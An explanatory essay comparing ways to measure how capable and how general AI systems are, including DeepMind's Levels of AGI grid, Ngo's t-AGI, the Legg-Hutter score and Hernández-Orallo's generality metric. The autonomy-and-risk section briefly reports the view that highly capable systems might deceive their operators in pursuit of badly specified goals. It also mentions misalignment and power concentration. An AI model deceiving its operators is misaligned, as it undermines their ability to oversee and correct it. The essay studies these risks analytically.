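# Paths to superintelligence, described by how capable and how general AI systems become

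## What capability, generality and a path to superintelligence mean

AlphaFold, a program made by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind classes its performance as superhuman because it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. AlphaFold cannot write a letter, whereas ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, could write letters, poems and short computer programs. ChatGPT could also give some answer to nearly any question, though most of its answers were mediocre. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) judged that the chatbots of September 2023 matched a skilled adult of middling ability at short essays and simple code. They rated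 the chatbots equal to an unskilled person or slightly better at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

Capability is how well a system performs, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it performs well on. AlphaFold, for example, is very capable but has almost no generality, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was fairly general but only modestly capable. Researchers sometimes plot AI systems on a graph with capability and generality as its axes, and draw the development of AI as a path across it. Superintelligence, a system that does virtually everything far better than people do, is in the corner where both are highest. People disagree about which route the path takes and where along it AI becomes dangerous.

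Capability is usually measured against people, but papers differ on which people to use. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A program that translates Finnish would do better than nearly everyone in that sample but might still do worse than half of professional translators.

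Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so how general a system is depends on the level chosen. The ChatGPT of 2023 performed at least as well as an unskilled person on a very wide range of tasks, but at least as well as the median skilled adult on little beyond short essays and simple code. A narrow system is one built for a single task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them.

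In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) criticised many accounts of intelligence for failing to separate capability from generality, since each may affect risk differently. They defined generality in a narrower mathematical sense, based on how sharply a system's success falls off as tasks get harder. They also doubted that the two are fully independent, because a system that specialises further may have less computing power left for other tasks.

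Both quantities summarize a capability profile, which gives a system's level in each of many skills. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that ranks a system against a sample of people on ten broad faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning and social understanding. A profile is jagged when it is far above human level in some skills and below it in others. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, recalls in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI did some work very well and other work very badly, in a pattern that did not match people's sense of which work was hard.

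*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of uneven ability. It measures how far Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was from the human average in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's scores spread. On a mathematics competition the model scored 1.99 above the average, in roughly the top 3% of contestants. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 1.02 below, in roughly the bottom 16%. The real unevenness was probably larger, because the contestants were a strong group and the puzzle-solvers were not. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its profile was both higher and smoother. People's abilities are uneven too, so the paper counts a profile as jagged only to the extent that its peaks and valleys differ from human ones.

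Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that performs as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use a similar definition. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because its stronger skills will have passed the human median by the time its weakest ones reach it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

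These differences can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above human level on virtually all tasks. For Genewein and colleagues, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would do so perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because better tools raise the level of human performance. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI. AlphaFold does not qualify because it excels in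 only one domain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book about AI and human extinction, also describe a lesser grade, "superhuman" AI, which is better overall than the smartest individuals but may be only slightly better.

### Paths, and what moves along them

A path, or trajectory, is how the levels of capability and generality of the best available systems change over time. "The best available systems" can mean several different things.

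A single system has one profile, but that profile depends on whether researchers measure the bare model or the model with its search engine, code tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues favour measuring the whole system, because that is what people use and its parts may not be separable. They admit the awkward result that a model then gains intelligence from the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the same model can have a very different profile as an AI agent, a system that acts as well as answers, when someone changes its tools or surroundings.

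The frontier is the best level that any system has reached in each skill at a given date. In 2023 the frontier included AlphaFold's protein structure prediction and ChatGPT's conversation, but no single system offered both. A profile of the frontier therefore looks more general than any single system.

A collection, meaning a set of systems that work together, can close some of that gap. A chatbot that can run AlphaFold has, for practical purposes, a superhuman skill that it never learned. A collection can also be made of copies, and Genewein and colleagues say a single ASI could be millions of instances of one system acting in parallel. Copies start with identical profiles, so adding more of them mainly increases how much work they do and how fast, although a large team can sometimes finish work that one member never could.

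With capability on the vertical axis and generality on the horizontal one, three simple paths lead to the far corner.

- **Deep first, then broad.** The path climbs steeply and then turns right. Developers make a system superhuman in one field and extend it to others. DeepMind's game-playing programs took a short walk of this kind, from Go in 2016 to one method for Go, chess and shogi two years later.
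- **Broad first, then deep.** The path runs right and then climbs. A system does thousands of things passably, and later versions do them well. Chatbots started out this way.
- **Both at once.** The path is a diagonal, along which systems take on new tasks while they improve at the old ones.

Much of the older writing about superintelligence pictures a sudden explosion in performance. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project description from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, asks whether "breadth growth" could replace that picture, and whether there are safe tradeoffs between general systems of limited capability and narrower, more capable ones. This is a good question because the three paths all lead to superintelligence but pass through different kinds of systems on the way. A deep-first path goes through years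 of powerful specialists, while a broad-first path goes through years of weak generalists. Which is safer depends on what it takes for AI to do serious damage.

### Dangerous thresholds and the order of skills

A dangerous threshold is a level of skill, in one area or several combined, at which a system could cause severe harm or enable someone else to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends largely setting AGI aside and watching for three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research that needs no human researchers. This is because AI abilities are jagged, meaning they don't all arrive together, so there is no single endpoint to watch for. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar list, which includes an AI that can engineer and produce pandemic pathogens and one that can run long campaigns against power grids or banks. They note that strategically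 relevant types of AI can arrive before or after AGI.

Other thresholds need a combination. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) places the greatest power and risk where high intelligence, generality and autonomy meet. Autonomy, meaning independence of action, is on neither axis of the map. Even a threshold with a single name can be a combination. Producing a new pathogen, for example, takes knowledge of viruses, planning, materials and laboratory technique. A missing skill can also create risk. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning, which they think may be a dangerous combination.

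None of this requires superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic about the dangers, call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

The order in which AI systems gain skills affects when they become dangerous. Suppose that a serious cyberattack takes two skills, finding flaws in software and sticking to a plan for several weeks. If flaw-finding comes first, an AI might be better at it than any human expert for years and still do limited harm on its own, until an ordinary improvement in planning makes it capable of the attack. If planning comes first, the date depends on flaw-finding instead. A threshold that requires several skills is reached when the last of them arrives, while the date of one that requires a single skill has no fixed relation to the date of AGI.

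However, people can supply the skill that an AI lacks. A criminal gang that can plan for weeks needs an AI only to find flaws, so AI may reach the threshold for misuse long before the threshold for acting alone.

The order in which capabilities arrive also affects how much warning people get. If planning arrives last, an average score barely changes in the critical month when it does. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set concrete triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues propose a more general warning sign. They compute a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a system's scores across all the skills in its profile, and suggest that a large change in the index from one model to the next may be an early sign of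 safety problems.

The paper's own example gives some reason for doubt. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two Gemini models, while performance on both tasks improved. A system's abilities can therefore become more even as the system becomes more dangerous. The illustrative formula also caps every score at three standard deviations from the human average, to keep extreme values from swamping the rest. A skill slightly beyond that limit then counts the same as one far beyond it, and a superintelligence's skills would be beyond it. An alarm for a particular danger probably has to measure the specific skills involved.

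### What two numbers leave out

The main difficulty with any map of this kind is that two numbers cannot describe a profile of hundreds of skills. Morris and colleagues mention an American database of occupations with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills. Even if a system could only pass or fail each of the 232 activities, there would be more than 10<sup>68</sup> ways to pass exactly half of them, all at the same point on the generality axis. Two systems at that point could therefore differ in whether they can write malicious software.

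Totals from real tests lose information in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers warn that a system could score 90 overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

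The size of the loss depends on how closely skills move together. If a model that is good at one thing were reliably good at the rest, a single number would be enough. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this by finding the weighted sum of test scores that best accounts for the differences among models. For 19 models and five benchmarks (general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), that sum captured 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40 to 60% in tests on people. Some of the 90% reflects release date, since later models are better at everything. With that effect removed, the figure was still 77%.

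The share of variation that one number captures may be falling. On four of the benchmarks, it was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release systems that reason at length before they answer. The later group contained four models, far too few to draw a conclusion, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. When the analysis pools all the models on those four benchmarks, the share stays above 90%.

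So a single score is a better summary than the number of skills would suggest, at least for exams of this sort. But the five benchmarks do not test virology, hacking or the ability to keep a project going for a month. A score that ranks models well on these benchmarks could be badly wrong about abilities they do not test, including most of those on the lists of dangerous thresholds.

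## Google DeepMind's grid of performance and generality levels

*Levels of AGI*, an influential paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AI systems into categories by performance and generality instead of scoring them. They first posted it in November 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation, which had made it easier to talk clearly about policy and progress for self-driving cars.

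Google DeepMind's grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. A robot body makes a system more general, but a system can count as AGI without one. From Level 2 upwards, performance is measured against skilled adults. The examples below are current as of 2023.

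| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; chatbots on short essays and simple code | None |
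| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this box is ASI) |

Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate, and some are shaky. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but the Expert row is defined by comparison with people who can draw, which is a much harder test. They add that DALL-E 2 may only have been Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

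The grid helps with arguments about whether AGI already exists, because many of them are about which performance level counts as AGI. In 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, which fits Emerging AGI on the grid. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, a standard that fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits Exceptional AGI.

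### What "most tasks" does to a rating

A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues include a performance requirement because a chatbot that attempts everything and often gets it wrong is not general in a useful sense. They don't require the same level on every task, because people's abilities are also uneven and nobody could list all the tasks.

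A system's level depends on how well it performs on "most" tasks, which could mean 51% of them or 95%. "Levels of AGI" doesn't set a number, though it suggests that the number will be very high and probably short of 100%. The choice can change a system's level. For example, a system might be at least Emerging on 95% of tasks, at least Competent on 70% and at least Expert on 40%. If "most" means more than half, this system is a Competent AGI. If it means 90%, the same system is only an Emerging AGI.

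A strict rule also makes the rating depend on a system's weakest skills. At 90%, a system moves up when its developers fix its worst failures. If it were already strong at hacking, it could become far better at it without changing rows.

The three percentages describe the imaginary system better than either rating does. *Intelligence*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, redraws the grid with two continuous axes, the percentage of people a system outperforms and the percentage of tasks on which it does so. In its rough estimates, a chess program like AlphaZero beats everyone at about 0.01% of cognitive tasks, while GPT-4 beat about half of skilled adults at 15 to 20% of tasks and at least matched unskilled people on a broader range. A system on this grid is a falling curve because it reaches higher levels on fewer tasks. The "most tasks" rule uses only one point on that curve.

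### The three paths on the grid

The broad-first path is easy to draw. A system enters the general column at Emerging, as ChatGPT did, and climbs.

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero illustrate the deep-first path. AlphaGo is an Exceptional narrow system, and AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi, is a Superhuman narrow one. AlphaZero was both stronger and broader than AlphaGo, but the grid shows only the gain in strength because three board games still count as narrow.

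If developers kept adding fields, the system would eventually move to the general column, and its performance level might drop when it did. For example, if engineers had connected AlphaFold to the ChatGPT of 2023, the combined system would have been superhuman at one task and Emerging at most others. It would therefore have been an Emerging AGI, four levels below AlphaFold alone, even though it could do everything AlphaFold could.

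The grid has only two columns, narrow and general, but a diagonal path needs intermediate degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for "specialized generalists" and proposes a path through it from Emerging AGI to Expert AGI. It gives two medical systems, MedPrompt and MedGemini, as examples of the first stage.

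### Autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from performance and generality. Better performance makes more autonomy workable, but designers and users still choose how much to allow. The autonomy scale has five levels above Level 0, where people do everything.

| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Capability likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
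| 1: Tool | Automates small sub-tasks under full human control | Competent narrow AI | Loss of human skills, disrupted industries |
| 2: Consultant | Does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Works with a person as an equal | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
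| 4: Expert | Leads the work, with human guidance | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Levels of AGI" also links risks to performance levels. Below Expert AGI, it predicts that most harm will come from what people do with AI, whether by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. The paper places most of the extreme risks at Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

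Tying the highest autonomy to the highest performance now looks too simple. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, already places Waymo's self-driving cars at the second-highest of six autonomy levels on a similar scale, although driving is a fairly narrow skill. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues judged AI models not yet general enough to be AGI, but they cite work in which AI autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

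Morris and colleagues could reply that their Level 5 assumes a system that can behave as intended without constant supervision and knows when to consult people. But a developer could give a system full autonomy before it meets those conditions, and that is when misalignment is most worrying.

### Time, group size and degrees of generality

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) measures performance by time instead of percentiles. It defines a "t-AGI" as an AI that, with no time limit of its own, beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

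A one-second AGI would beat people at recognising objects and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would beat them at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and writing short articles. A one-month AGI would beat them at founding a company or making new scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI at basically everything, since people can usually divide longer projects into parts. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

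A second number, n, extends the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty, and compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of laser sensor. Each might take a person a month, but the commenter thought that AI would soon manage the summary, while the design required developing new concepts that nobody had written down. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise assume.

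*AI Safety 101*, a textbook chapter from 2024, points out that the definition doesn't limit how many copies of an AI may run or how much computing power they may use. If someone could split a one-minute task into one-second pieces, many one-second AGIs might together amount to a one-minute AGI. Ngo thinks the hard part is usually getting an AI to do a task at all, and that once it can, the task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

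Ngo's definition still says "most cognitive tasks", so it does nothing to refine generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do the reverse. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify these systems, presents their scale as a response to the two-column grid. Above a zero level for systems that can't do anything, it has five levels:

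1. One task, such as a single game.
2. A family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. Several areas that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
4. The majority of human cognitive areas.
5. Every human cognitive task.

On this scale, AlphaGo is at level 1 and Waymo is at level 2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic that could also operate a computer, are both at level 3. AlphaZero would count as a step up from AlphaGo because it plays more board games.

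The scale's weakness is that levels 1 and 2 require mastery, while levels 3 and 4 only require a system to operate successfully. ChatGPT-3.5 could therefore rank above AlphaGo in generality by being mediocre at many things. That may be the right ranking, but the scale still needs to be paired with a performance level, as in the original grid.

### How the 2026 definitions stretch the top of the grid

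On the original grid, ASI begins when a general system outperforms every individual. *From AGI to ASI*, published by Genewein and colleagues in June 2026, raises the threshold much higher, to outperforming tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. In Ngo's notation, that is roughly a (10 years, tens of thousands)-AGI. This group is far smaller than Ngo's eight billion people, but its members are all experts and have ten times as long.

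Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the level of the median person and equate it with Competent AGI, near the middle of the grid. But Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult, and the median person can't program or draft a contract. A system could match the median person on most tasks and still be well short of Competent, so the looser definition could give an earlier date for AGI.

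This leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system that equalled human experts at everything but never surpassed them would fall within that gap, and Genewein and colleagues don't give such a system a separate name. The rest of their paper examines four routes from AGI to ASI.

They also considered a higher bar for ASI, which a system would meet if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its general intelligence. They decided against this partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to use the system to produce things they find worthwhile.

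### The Legg-Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues are comfortable defining AGI and ASI loosely in *From AGI to ASI* because they see intelligence as a continuum with a formal measure. Legg and Hutter set out that measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and Shane Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI*.

The informal idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards, provided that a computer could simulate it. The total reward available in each environment is at most 1. The score is:

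Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score is a weighted sum of the expected rewards over all possible environments.

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Some weighting is necessary because an average over infinitely many environments can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well under this weighting.

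Specialized systems score poorly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add less than 10<sup>−300</sup> to the score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation. It usually repeats the best action and occasionally tries one at random. This learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn basic patterns in almost any environment.

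The score combines depth and breadth into one number. In three environments with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a specialist that earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others scores 1/4. A generalist that earns half the reward in all three also scores 1/4. These two agents could be in different columns and rows of the DeepMind grid, even though their scores are equal.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few below that determine nearly the whole score. The paper also notes that the score depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language changes K by a limited number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides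 an environment's weight by about a million.

The score could miss dangerous abilities. Breaking into a bank's network or designing a virus presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could become excellent at either with almost no effect on its score. Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally, and suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of human interest. They also explain that it applies to a system that learns throughout its life. For a language model, it would therefore rate the design and training method, whereas the grid rates the finished model. The score supports the idea of a continuum above human level, but it can't place a particular chatbot on that continuum.

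### Speed and a moving baseline

The grid ranks its levels but doesn't specify the distances between them. If a skill follows a bell curve, going from the 50th to the 90th percentile takes 1.28 standard deviations, and going from the 90th to the 99th takes 1.04. The size of the last step, from the 99th percentile to outperforming everyone, depends on how many people there are. The best of a million people would be about 2.4 standard deviations beyond the 99th percentile, and the best of a billion would be further.

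If the best general system reached Competent in one year, Expert in the next and Exceptional in the third, the grid wouldn't show whether progress had been steady. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that it may speed up once systems can learn new skills. But the grid only records when systems reach each level, and it can't record progress beyond the top row, where AlphaFold and a successor a thousand times more accurate would be in the same box.

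Ngo's scale does better because it uses units of time. Replying to a comment on the post, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, systems would take about six years to go from one second to one day, counting a day's work as roughly 10,000 seconds. The commenter expected growth to start more slowly and then accelerate, because systems that were good at half-hour tasks would speed up AI research. A later reader thought the commenter's forecast was holding up well. People could not use the DeepMind grid to state or settle this disagreement.

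Another problem with percentiles is that people change. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools. They suggest that it depends on the task, and that a self-driving car, for example, should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues say that people should at least have the same tools as the AI.

That is fair for a single test, but it means an unchanged program's rating can shift over time. If translators start using AI assistants, the median translator improves, and a translation program could drop from Competent to Emerging. If people instead rely on AI so much that their own skills decline, which is the first risk in the autonomy table, the program could move up.

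Genewein and colleagues avoid this drift for ASI by fixing the technology at its 2010 level. But nobody can run their test, since it would take tens of thousands of experts and ten years. The closest substitute is a historical comparison, in which researchers take a problem that a whole scientific field worked on from 2010 to 2020 and see whether an AI system makes more progress from the same starting point. They would have to exclude everything written after 2010 from the system's training data, which might otherwise contain the answer.

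## A mathematical measure that separates generality from capability

A rating that compares AI with people shifts when people change. Task difficulty can give a steadier scale if it comes from the tasks themselves. For example, remembering 40 smells is harder than remembering 10 for anyone. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to define separate measures of capability and generality, and applies them to people, other animals and AI systems.

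They start from the agent characteristic curve. Researchers give a system many tasks, sort the tasks by difficulty h, and plot the system's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty. The curve usually falls from left to right. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Adding a thousand impossible tasks to the test sharply lowers the system's average score but leaves its capability at 5.

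Generality depends on where the successes fall. In this sense of the word, a perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. To measure how far a real system is from that ideal, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

If the curve drops straight from 1 to 0 at difficulty c, then M is c²/2 and the capability is c, so 2M − Ψ² is zero. Any other curve with the same area has swapped some successes on easy tasks for successes on hard ones, which makes M larger. Spread and generality follow from this:

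S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Spread has a simple interpretation when the curve never rises. Suppose a system has a breaking point in each subject and solves every task below it but none above it. Its capability is then the average of the breaking points, and its spread is their standard deviation.

### Four agents and a path between them

The four imaginary agents below face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

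| Agent | Success rate | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% up to 2, then 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Stretched | 100% up to 2, then 30% | 4.4 | 16.4 | 3.67 | 0.27 |
| Patchy | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solid | 100% up to 5, then 0% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |

For the stretched agent, the area Ψ is 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4, and M is 2 + 0.3 × (10² − 2²)/2 = 16.4. So 2M − Ψ² is 32.8 − 19.36 = 13.44, and its square root is about 3.67.

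Suppose these are four successive versions of one system, in the order of the table. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and spread on the vertical axis, the path starts low on the left, climbs to the right through the stretched and patchy versions, then drops straight down to the solid one. On a test with equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty, the versions would score 20%, 44%, 50% and 50%. The score would stay the same in the last step, although the system's behaviour would change greatly as it went from patchy to solid.

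Now suppose that some harmful task has a difficulty of 8. The beginner can't do it. The stretched version succeeds 30% of the time and the patchy version 50%, while the solid version can't do it at all. The danger appears and then disappears, even though capability never falls along the path. The last step is the least realistic, because real developers would rarely give up success on hard tasks. But the example shows that one system may be able to do a dangerous task that an equally capable system can't.

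The curve also doesn't show whether that 30% reflects chance on each attempt or differences between tasks. A system with an independent 30% chance on every attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. A system that always solves three kinds of task in ten and always fails at the rest has the same curve, but gains nothing from trying again.

Infinite values are awkward, and the formula gives a spread of zero even to a system that fails at everything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also use a normalised generality score from −1 to +1. A curve that drops sharply scores +1, a flat curve scores 0, and a system that solves only the hardest tasks scores −1. The beginner and the solid agent both score +1, and the patchy agent scores 0.

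*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why generality can't be measured simply by how little a system's scores vary between tasks. Scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 have a higher variance than scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3, though the pattern is the same. When each task is pass or fail, the average score determines the variance, so the variance adds no information.

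The 2021 paper gives an example in which variance picks the wrong agent as more general. Two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first scores above zero on every task, with a variance of 0.016, while the second scores zero on two of them, with a variance of 0.203. The first agent's lower variance makes it look more general, but sorting the tasks by difficulty shows that it failed every question in one of four subject areas, including the easy ones. The second agent did well on easy questions and badly on hard ones.

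### Results from people, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to new data on maze-solving and to results from many earlier experiments. The table gives the average normalised generality in each group and its correlation with capability.

| Test | Subjects | What makes a task hard | Generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features such as size and number of steps | 0.31 | 0.03 |
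| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Distorted images | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Rank needed among the players | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Rank needed among the orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

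The maze results are good evidence that capability and generality can vary independently. How capable people were barely predicted how consistent they were (the correlation was 0.03). About 13% of them had negative scores, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. They may have used strategies that suited only certain layouts, such as staying near the middle.

Two programs built around arithmetic progressions and tested on the letter series are small examples of narrow systems. They reached capabilities between 11 and 12, a strong result, but were less general than most of the people tested. They could continue some difficult series that followed the kind of pattern they were built for, but missed easy ones based on other patterns.

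In a separate set of simple learning tasks, however, Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, had about the same capability as people but higher generality.

The image test differs from the others. Subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clean pictures it matched. Humans scored highest on both measures, and the correlation was 0.92. But that figure comes from only eight groups and a small range of difficulties, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the set-up may have produced it.

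The ten rats had nearly flat curves, with performance slipping long before any supposed limit on how many odours they could remember and continuing well beyond it. This cast doubt on the assumption, which scientists often make when scoring this test, that a rat remembers perfectly up to some number of odours and then fails.

In the 1920s the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different tests were less closely correlated among more able people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal one. If AI followed the same pattern, systems would become more specialised as they became more capable. The 2021 study found no general sign of this, and Hernández-Orallo had found none in 2019 among video-game programs or simple artificial agents. However, both studies compared different systems at one time, so they are only indirect evidence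 about how systems change as developers improve them.

### The grid world with pits

Burden and Hernández-Orallo applied characteristic curves to AI safety a year before the 2021 study and added a third factor, control. They use "control" to mean how reliable and deliberate a system's behaviour is, so it measures predictability.

Their example is a grid of cells. An agent starts in one cell and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal in another, moving up, down, left or right. Some cells are pits, and an agent that falls into a pit can't get out. Risk is the probability of falling in. The difficulty of a grid is the probability that an agent moving at random would fail to reach the goal in time.

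An agent that can reach only nearby goals is general but not very capable. One that finds goals only in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goals were there during training, is specialised. Control is highest when the cells an agent will visit are easy to guess. It is defined as the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the visited cells, where entropy measures unpredictability. An agent that takes the same short route every time has much more control than one that wanders.

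Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, since an agent that strays less from a successful route is less likely to hit a pit. They ran no experiments in this grid, however. Their position paper defines the measures and argues for them, and its only curve uses data from a 2011 study of a learning program.

That argument applies only to grids where the agent nearly always succeeds, say at least 95% of the time, because they average control only over those grids. An agent in a pit can't reach the goal, so its chance of falling into one on those grids is already at most 5%. Most falls would happen on the harder grids left out of the average.

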